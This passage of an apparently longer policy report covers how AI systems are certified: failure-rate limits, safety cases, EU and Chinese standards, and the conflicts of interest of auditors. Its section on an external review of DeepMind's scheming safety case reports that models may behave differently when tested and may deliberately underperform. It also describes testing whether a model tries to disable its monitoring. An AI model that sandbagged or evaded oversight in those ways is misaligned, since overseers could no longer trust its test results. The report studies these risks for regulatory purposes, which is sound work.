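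The fifth step removes most of the saving. Levy and Perl calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions and which they admit is very conservative. In its standard form, the formula requires about 150 million pictures to support a limit of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, compared with 30,000 trials without a failure under the rule of three. For one in a billion, the target in their braking example, it requires more than a billion billion pictures. They give no sample size or measured failure rate for that example.

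The method is even harder to apply to language models. When researchers simulated typing errors, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer held. The estimates could still be close, as in one check where the method gave 94.44% and the true figure was 94.61%. That error is small enough for a limit of one in 20, but it is more than a million times larger than a limit of one in a billion. The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range, and the developer has to repeat the test after every significant update.

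An authority could adopt the first half of the proposal without the second. It could publish a limit on missed collapsed lungs and let developers use ordinary trials to show that their systems meet it. Doctors and patients could then argue about whether the limit was strict enough, which they cannot do when a developer chooses it privately. For rare disasters, a published limit would at least make clear how far the available tests are from showing that a system meets it.

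### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each reason it gives. It replaces a single pass mark. The X-ray program's safety case might combine its test results with a hospital rule that a radiologist reads every image within two hours, whether or not the program flags it. Using the program could then be safe enough even if nobody can show that it misses fewer than one collapsed lung in 10,000.

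The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

The main objection to safety cases is that the developer writes them. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to look for evidence that the model is safe, and its staff may overlook contrary evidence without meaning to. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines how well one safety case held up when outsiders reviewed it.

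Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that causing such harm would require both a basic awareness of its situation and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. It reported that Gemini had failed tests of these abilities.

The reviewers first questioned whether severe harm requires such stealth. Nobody was hiding anything when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, or when a software error in 2012 cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of trading. The safety case also did not define severe harm or specify which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees might use the model, and for what.

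The tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini could not do the tasks DeepMind had set, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and the reviewers found no proof ruling out that Gemini had deliberately done badly.

DeepMind deserves credit for publishing an argument detailed enough to criticise, and it may have intended the document as research rather than as the basis for a release. The review suggests that outside scrutiny can correct some of a developer's bias with a manageable amount of effort. Six people spent about four person-months on it, so the same team working full time would need roughly three weeks. This estimate covers only one round of review and doesn't include time for the developer to reply or run new tests.

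Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write their safety cases when the model is finished and to base them mainly on tests that found nothing dangerous. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the product is retired. Feakins and colleagues compare the AI developers' approach to calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash during tests, when its safety comes from decisions made throughout its design. For an AI model, those decisions might include leaving dangerous biology out of the training data.

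Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases, which he thinks harm people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. They accept that a bad one can become "paper safety", a document produced only to approve a decision the company has already made. An authority can reduce that danger by asking for the argument before training begins, while the developer can still easily change the design.

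### Risks without an agreed measure

Pass marks and safety cases both depend on being able to recognise a failure. A later scan can show whether the X-ray program was right about a collapsed lung, but experts have not agreed on what to measure for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. A tester could count how often a model tries to disable its monitoring in a simulated office. Even 30,000 simulations without an attempt would only put an upper limit on the rate in that simulation, and nobody knows how to convert that limit into the chance of losing control of the model in the real world.

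Khan's commentary on OpenAI's June plan identifies the same gap for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Even for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where testers have more experience, there are no agreed evaluation methods. The plan would still require developers to assess all these risks, and it does not define "severe risk", a term on which several of its duties depend.

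OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the missing measures of self-improvement with developers and other experts. CAISI needs the companies' knowledge, but a company that helps choose the measure also helps decide whether its own model counts as dangerous. Khan recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over what they contain.

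## Mandatory technical standards

A safety rule can set a pass mark, specify exactly which precaution firms must take, or require them to search for dangers themselves and act on what they find. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, explains the choice by dividing a firm's work into planning, acting and producing a result. A rule can apply at any of these stages. The paper draws on rules for food safety, industrial accidents and toxic chemicals.

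### Three kinds of requirement

| Kind | Example for the X-ray program | What the regulator must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive: do this | Show a warning on images from any make of scanner missing from the training data | Whether the warning appears |
| Performance-based: achieve this result | Catch at least 92% of collapsed lungs in patients lying in bed | The result, on images the firm has not used |
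| Management-based: run this process | List the ways the program could fail, test for each one, keep records and correct the faults | Whether the list is thorough and the firm follows its own process |

Prescriptive rules, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, are the easiest to check. If a rule requires a program to display a warning when it receives an image from an unfamiliar scanner, an inspector can feed it such an image and look for the warning. But the regulator has to know in advance which precaution works, and a firm that finds a better one must still install the required one.

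A performance-based rule lets the firm, which usually knows its product best, choose the method. The regulator then has to measure the result, which for the X-ray program requires a large collection of images with confirmed diagnoses. But no test is long enough to measure the risk of the rarest disasters, such as those in aviation.

Coglianese and Lazer consider management-based rules most useful where firms differ too much for one precaution to suit them all and the result is hard to measure. Both conditions hold for much of AI, which helps explain why so many AI rules take this form, including the safety frameworks that California and New York require. But the inspector's job is harder under these rules, because a complete file shows only that the firm held meetings and filled in forms. To learn whether the firm overlooked patients in bed, the inspector must know enough about X-rays to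 list the dangers independently and compare the two lists.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force in the EU

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set out only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act follows this model for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes most of the process:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies. For the AI Act it asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.
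2. A joint committee called JTC 21, which the two organisations set up in June 2021, writes the drafts. Experts apply to join through their national standards body. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft.
3. The national bodies collect comments on each draft in a public enquiry and then normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission reviews the finished standard. If it accurately reflects the law, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches each legal requirement to clauses of the standard.

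Citation turns the document into a harmonised standard, and a product that follows it is presumed to conform with the law. An authority that doubts the product then has to prove that the product breaks the law. A firm may meet the law in another way, but it must then prove that its method is sufficient. Under some product laws, following harmonised standards also lets a maker choose an assessment procedure without a notified body. Most firms therefore have strong reasons to follow the standard, although it is formally voluntary.

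If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, for example one that neglects fundamental rights, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. These carry the same presumption of conformity as the standards. A firm that departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

### Tracing the accuracy requirement

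Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider's instructions must include the accuracy level and the measure used. The article sets no minimum figure, because it applies to programs that read X-rays, sort job applications and score exams.

The Commission passed the question to JTC 21 when it requested accuracy specifications. One of the resulting draft European standards, prEN 18281, covers computer vision, the field the X-ray program belongs to. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), the draft had completed its public enquiry by July 2026, and the committee was working through the comments before another vote.

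The measure of accuracy a standard uses can matter as much as the pass mark. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung. A program that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. A program that catches 92 of the 100 and wrongly flags 300 healthy patients is right only 97% of the time, but it is far more useful. A standard based on the share of correct answers would favour the program that never detects a collapsed lung.

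Even with a good measure, a general computer vision standard can hardly set the right pass mark for detecting collapsed lungs, because it must also suit cameras that look for intruders. The decision about what is "appropriate" may therefore pass from lawmakers to the committee and then to the firm, and the notified body would be the first outsider to question the firm's answer.

### Two missed deadlines

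The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. After CEN and CENELEC missed it, the Commission updated the request and gave them until August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament. By late October 2026, only one standard had completed the whole process. The table shows where the main drafts stood in July, according to Danish Standards, and the later steps of the finished standard.

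| Subject | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted 12 July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Enquiry finished, comments under review |
| Taxonomy | prEN 18288 | In enquiry until 16 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In enquiry until 30 July |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In enquiry until 30 July |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In enquiry until 20 August |
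| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission, enquiry expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission, enquiry expected in September |

JTC 21 has published other documents, such as a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but they do not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

Part of the delay arose because the Commission sent its first request before the AI Act was final and had to amend the request afterwards. JTC 21 also could not simply adopt existing international standards. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, covers AI management systems, but the Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management the Act requires, so JTC 21 had to write a new one. Reaching consensus within the committee took further time.

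In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures: a small group would finish six delayed drafts, and a draft approved at the enquiry stage could skip the formal vote. If it did, the committee would address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The quality management standard still went through a formal vote.

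The Commission cited that standard just under a year after its enquiry began on 30 October 2025. If the enquiries on the bias and data quality drafts began in September 2026 and the drafts move at the same pace, the Commission will cite them around September 2027. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* forecasts publication of the logging standard on 30 May 2027, and a three-month review like the first one would then last until the end of August. Such forecasts can be too late. The iTeh Standards entry for the quality management draft gave January 2027, about half a year after the actual date.

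### The postponement of July 2026

Because the standards were not in place, EU lawmakers postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties for these systems were due to apply. The new dates are in the regulation's text on EUR-Lex.

| Class of system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III), such as sorting job applications | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
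| Products under other EU safety laws, and their safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The EU now treats machinery separately. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards.

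The European Union's lawmakers attributed the postponement mainly to delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. They expected that keeping the original date would raise compliance costs by more than it was worth. In the European Parliament, 423 members voted for the change, 57 voted against and 174 abstained, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

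The case for waiting for a standard is strongest where firms need a common measure. A company that spent a year proving its program's accuracy by one method might have to start again if the standard required another. Authorities in different countries might also interpret "appropriate" differently. The case is weaker for duties such as keeping records and looking for risks, which a competent firm can begin without a standard.

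The delay harms people who apply for jobs or loans. If a hiring program screens 100,000 applicants a month and wrongly rejects 1% of them because of a fault that the new duties would have exposed, it will wrongly reject 16,000 people over the 16-month delay. The delay also extends the exemption for unchanged designs to more systems, such as a hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027.

Critics can also point out that companies help write the standards and received more time when the standards came late. This does not show that anyone stalled, but it gives industry little reason to hurry. The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would have made this problem worse by starting the duties only once standards were available, or on the dates above at the latest. The final law fixes the dates, so delays at JTC 21 cannot move them. But if the drafts follow the timetable above,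 firms will have the complete set of standards only about three months before December 2027, and another missed deadline would bring pressure for another postponement.

Lawmakers could have asked the European Commission to use its fallback and write common specifications, but it would have needed many of the same skills. According to the Commission, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. Writing specifications is a larger task than commenting on drafts.

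### China's labelling standard

Chinese national standards are either recommended, with numbers beginning "GB/T", or mandatory, with numbers beginning "GB". A firm cannot choose another way to meet a mandatory standard. GB 45438-2025, which tells companies how to label AI-generated content, has applied since 1 September 2025. It supports labelling rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with three other government bodies.

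The standard is largely prescriptive. A visible label must include a term for AI and a word meaning "generated" or "synthesised". On an image, the height of the lettering must be at least 5% of the image's shorter side. A video must show a label for at least two seconds at the start. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or tones that spell "AI" in Morse code. A file's metadata must also record that AI made the content and identify the company that provided the service.

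An inspector can check all of this with simple software and no knowledge of how the model works. The public draft appeared in September 2024, so the standard took about a year to go from draft to binding rule. The EU took 41 months to go from its first request to its first citation. This comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage in speed, because it is much easier to set a standard for the size of a label than for the quality of a company's management.

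The AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a way that machines can detect, using methods that are effective and robust as far as technically feasible. Systems already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Companies can find methods in a voluntary code of practice, but following it gives them no presumption of conformity.

A European authority therefore needs the expertise to judge whether a company's marking is robust. A Chinese inspector can confirm that a label is 50 pixels high, but that does not show whether the marking survives cropping or a screenshot that loses the hidden data. China tries to limit this problem with further rules that forbid malicious removal of labels and require online platforms to check for them.

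### Who decides, and in whose interest

Some technical questions are also questions about rights. Suppose a hiring program shortlists 40% of male applicants and 32% of female applicants. A standard on bias might allow this because the women's rate is 80% of the men's, or it might require 90%. It might instead compare how often the program wrongly rejects qualified men and women, which can give a different result. Engineers can explain what each test measures, but they have no special authority to decide how much inequality is acceptable.

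Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, took this concern to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016, so the public should be able to see who writes them. In March 2024, the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards (Euronews, 2024), but that ruling concerned finished documents. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are confidential. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, the Commission replied that it had no documents showing them.

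The European Commission defends the system by arguing that public officials keep control at the start and end of the process. They write the request, seven of them observe the committee's work, and the Commission can refuse to cite the resulting standard. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission then decides whether to restrict or withdraw the standard. The Commission also says it has no power to interfere with technical content that satisfies the law. On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case without finding maladministration. Two days later, European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that the Ombudsman had asked the Commission for more openness.

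The Commission can refuse a standard, but if it rejected the bias standard in the autumn of 2027, firms would face the December deadline without one. The AI Act mostly leaves others to decide what difference is acceptable and how to measure it. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by setting the acceptable difference themselves and leaving the committee to specify how to measure it, much as Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the acceptable failure rate.

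The same complaint alleged that a few large companies dominate the work. This is plausible, since a large company can pay staff to attend meetings for years. However, outsiders cannot easily check it while the experts' affiliations remain unpublished. Public money helps other participants only a little. The EU-funded StandICT programme has given over €7 million to more than 900 experts on digital standards of all kinds, an average of somewhat under €8,000 each.

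CEN and CENELEC can answer that outside groups take part. *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning. CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. And a committee without industry experts would know too little about the systems its standards cover. But the emergency measures of October 2025 weaken this answer, because a small drafting group has fewer seats for outsiders and can leave their comments until the next version. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to European standard-setting in general to make it faster and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). These two aims can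 conflict, since agreement usually takes longer when more people are involved.

### Standards that age

When the Commission made its first request in May 2023, most people used AI models to answer questions. By the time it cited the first standard, companies were selling agents that carry out long tasks on their own. The July regulation lists agentic AI among the "emerging" technologies in its categories for notified bodies.

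How quickly a standard becomes outdated depends largely on its type. A rule to keep records of tests applies to agents as well as chatbots, but a list of approved test questions may be out of date within months. This is a good reason to write management-based standards for AI and keep test methods in shorter documents that a committee can revise separately. This approach helps less where no standard exists. As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, so their developers have only the code of practice.

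### Good procedures and unsafe products

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the new quality management standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. The X-ray firm could follow the standard exactly and still release a program that misses almost a fifth of patients with collapsed lungs. For example, it might set itself a target of catching 80% of cases, test the program carefully, and release it after recording a result of 81%.

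The presumption of conformity limits the damage because it covers only the legal requirements that a standard addresses. For EN 18286, that is the duty in Article 17 to have a quality management system. The firm would still have to show that 81% is an "appropriate" level of accuracy under Article 15, and an authority could disagree.

This protection works only if someone asks about accuracy separately. A hospital that sees a reference to an official AI Act standard may assume that the standard covers the program's performance, and an inspector with little time may check only that the file is well kept. Until the Commission cites standards on accuracy and risk management, a firm will be able to meet the only harmonised standard for the AI Act even if its program is inaccurate.

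## Who checks compliance: developers, private assessors or the state

A standard protects people only if someone checks that products meet it. The developer can check its own product, a private assessor can check it for a fee, or a regulator's own staff can check it.

| | Developer | Private assessor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest, because it already has the staff and test data | A fee for each assessment, plus the state's cost of supervising assessors | Salaries and equipment, even in quiet years |
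| Speed | Can start at once | Depends on how many qualified assessors there are | Depends on staffing, and a backlog delays everyone |
| Expertise | Knows the product best | Can compare products from many firms | Can use classified information but struggles to match industry pay |
| Conflict of interest | Wants to sell the product | Wants the developer to hire it again | Gets more blame for accidents than for delays, and may face political pressure |

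If the X-ray firm checks its own program, the checkers work for managers who want to sell it and who can weaken the check without telling anyone outside the firm. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues for independent certification partly for this reason, and points out that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division.

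A private assessor has a different problem, because leniency can be more profitable than strictness. Suppose it earns $50,000 a year from the X-ray firm and expects to keep the firm as a client for ten years. Refusing a certificate could cost it $500,000 if the firm moves to a more lenient rival. Passing a faulty program costs the assessor money only if someone later traces the harm to its work. If that has a 2% chance of happening and would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $200,000, less than the $500,000 in fees it could lose by refusing.

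### What the EU leaves to developers

The AI Act uses all three kinds of assessor. For most of the listed high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, developers assess their own systems, and no outsider has to read the technical file before a system goes on sale. Developers check their quality management and the technical file against the law, sign a declaration and register the system in an EU database.

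Developers also make the first decision about whether a system is high-risk. A system with a listed use falls outside the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow preparatory task. The developer must register the system and record its reasons, which a national authority can ask to see. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, which include many hiring programs.

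Biometrics is the only listed use that may need a notified body. Developers can do without one if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the requirements, but the Commission has so far cited only the standard on quality management. If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority does the assessment.

AI in a product follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product, so the X-ray program needs a notified body. Some product laws let makers skip outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, allows this for products containing high-risk AI only if the maker has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

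Notified bodies need a separate designation for AI. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, said in early 2026 that "only a small number" had one, without giving a figure, and that several member states had not yet set up the authority that designates notified bodies. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May that designation procedures for its field might not start until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess all the AI devices before August 2028.

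The July regulation eases the shortage by letting bodies that already assess medical devices also assess the AI in them, as long as an authority has checked their independence and competence under device law. These bodies must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for products take effect. Experience with X-ray machines does not guarantee that a body can judge a neural network, so the regulation also adds a list of codes that tie each designation to particular types of AI.

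Scholars have criticised the AI Act for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess, according to the journal article *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). Much of the best evidence on whether such contracts distort results comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports.

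Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample contained 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. About half kept the ordinary system. For the other half, chosen at random, four things changed over two years:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
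2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants in the ordinary system paid 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

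The low price under the ordinary system suggested that some auditors were not taking all their measurements. To check, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants in that system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. The table shows that auditors also reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

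| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported compliance for 29% of readings. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so it is unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. The reform did not end false reporting, since auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the engineers did.

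Six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the ordinary group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

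The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator was far more likely to impose severe penalties for large violations, so more honest audits mainly threatened these plants. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, over 70% of the regulator's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. For plants up to 50% over the limit, fewer than 10% were.

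Duflo and colleagues estimate, tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They could not measure how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but it began at the same time for every plant in the reformed group. The researchers also expect the changes to work best together. Higher fees without re-checks, for example, would let an auditor keep the extra money and still invent the readings.

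### How far the result carries over to AI

The researchers caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, but they believe the same conflict of interest exists wherever firms hire their own auditors. The case for borrowing the reform is strongest for products like the X-ray program, because a second assessor can run the program on a new set of images and compare the share of collapsed lungs it catches with the first assessor's figure. This often costs less than a factory visit.

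Re-checking is harder when the assessor has to give an opinion. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest experts can disagree about whether a developer has done enough to prevent a loss of control. If assessors' pay depended on agreeing with the re-checker, they would have a reason to guess the re-checker's opinion instead of giving their own. A regulator could still pay for accuracy on the parts of an assessment that others can reproduce, such as tests of hacking ability.

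Random assignment would also work less well in frontier AI because it has far fewer companies. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, so a factory was unlikely to be assigned a friendly one. If there were only three qualified assessors for frontier models, a developer would get its favourite a third of the time. Changing assessors frequently would also waste the months each one spends learning how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business.

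The experiment also dealt with auditors' dishonesty more than their ignorance. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution, but the ordinary system gave them little reason to do it properly. An AI assessor with no financial interest in the result can still miss a dangerous capability because nobody has a reliable test for it.

Honest reports changed the factories' behaviour because the regulator could shut the factories down. OpenAI's June plan is not backed by such a threat, and the experiment gives no evidence that bad publicity and lawsuits would be enough to change behaviour.

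The EU has adopted part of the Gujarat design for a small group of systems. When a system under the AI Office's supervision needs outside assessment, the developer applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body performs badly. The arrangement mainly covers biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that form part of a very large online platform. The developer cannot choose a lenient assessor, but it still pays the notified body directly, and the regulation does not require random assignment or re-checks.

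### The PIP implants

An assessor can also fail by examining the wrong thing. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. Its application described a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's design file and quality management system, so the implants carried the CE mark.

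TÜV Rheinland's staff visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the EU's Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). They always announced their visits, which gave the company time to hide the industrial gel. During those years they never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

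French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that unusually many implants had ruptured. The FDA had inspected PIP's factory ten years earlier because the company wanted to sell a different implant, filled with salt water, in the United States. The agency sent PIP a warning letter about its manufacturing.

The Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. An assessor that does not look for such evidence is less likely to find it. The EU's 2017 medical device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. In 2021 a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent, though the company maintains that PIP deceived it.

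Random assignment and a common pool might not have prevented this fraud, because an honest assessor who reads only the file can miss it too. Buying a few implants from hospitals and testing the gel would have worked much better. Similarly, an assessor could test the copy of the X-ray program that a hospital uses, because the firm could submit one version and sell another, perhaps unintentionally if it has released an update since. For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the assessor could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with that of the model customers use.

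### The Boeing 737 MAX

For decades, the FAA has let aircraft makers' employees do some type certification work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than government engineers do, and the FAA has too few staff to check every part itself. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees took part in this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after a faulty sensor reading activated it. The failure in certification developed in stages:

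1. The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.
2. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single sensor could now activate it.
3. Some FAA staff learned of the change, but those who decided what pilots had to learn did not. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived them.
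4. The manuals and required training therefore did not mention MCAS, and pilots had to work out during an emergency why the nose kept dropping.

Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that Boeing had surveyed the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

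Airline accident rates fell over much of the period in which the FAA relied on makers' employees, so the disaster does not show that delegation always makes products less safe. A government engineer might also have misjudged how quickly pilots would react. But delegation made it easier for a critical change to go unnoticed, because the people who knew about it worked for the company that benefited if it was treated as minor. In response, a 2020 law required makers to disclose more safety-critical information and gave the FAA a say in which employees act on its behalf.

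An AI developer that assesses its own models has the same problem with changes. Suppose its safety team approves a model that can only answer questions, and the product team later lets it run programs without supervision. The first assessment may no longer apply, but reopening it would delay the launch. Amodei proposed in November that outside evaluators work inside the company. They would be better placed to object because another organisation would employ them, but they would still need the right to be told about every significant change.

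### Licensed verifiers in the United States

In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the US House of Representatives published a discussion draft that would require private audits of frontier AI developers. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would have CAISI license independent verification organisations. Developers above the revenue and computing thresholds used in California and New York would have to hire one within a year of the law's passage, and then be audited every six months.

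To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a detailed plan for its audits. CAISI would approve the plan only if it was adequate for each kind of catastrophic risk in the draft. The developer would have to give the organisation access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. The audit would cover whether the developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough.

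The draft defines "good enough" as a level of protection at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is broader than a checklist of procedures, but it is extremely difficult for an auditor to apply. An auditor would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic, and two auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

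The organisation would have seven days to tell CAISI if new information undermined an earlier finding, and seven days to refer to the US attorney general any violation that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to order compliance and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. A year of violations could therefore cost a developer $365 million, far more than the fines in California or New York for a single violation.

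Unlike the Gujarat reform, the draft leaves the main conflict of interest in place, because the developer chooses and pays the organisation that verifies its models. Several provisions would limit the damage. CAISI could require additional audits to reproduce earlier findings, which could work as re-checks if a different organisation did them. It would also have to revoke the licence of an organisation that no longer met the independence rules or that had verified models without adequate protection.

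Other provisions weaken the incentives. A licensed organisation could not be sued over a catastrophe caused by a model it had audited, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade more organisations to enter a new and risky business, but it removes the threat of liability that could make them careful. The draft also exempts audit reports from freedom of information requests, so outside researchers could not easily compare an auditor's findings with a model's later behaviour.

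The audit requirement would expire three years after the law took effect unless Congress renewed it. The first audit could come a year after the law passed, which would leave about two years to judge whether the system worked. That may be too short to learn much about rare disasters, but CAISI could still find out whether auditors reproduce each other's test results.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. OpenAI's June plan uses SB 315 as one of its models for a federal law. Under the plan, an auditor would check each year whether a developer follows its safety framework and has suitable internal controls.

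In a commentary on OpenAI's plan, Khan objects that such an audit tests compliance with rules the developer wrote. If the framework requires 100 tests for biological risks, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran them, even if 1,000 were needed. The audit also would not check whether the developer's public report was complete or whether the developer had good reasons to withhold parts of it. The House draft goes further on the first point by requiring auditors to judge the framework as well.

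Khan also points out that few organisations are qualified to audit frontier AI. The wait until 2028 gives Illinois some time for more to emerge. A legal duty to hire an auditor creates demand, but if there are few good auditors when it takes effect, developers may have to choose among weak ones.

### Regulators that compete

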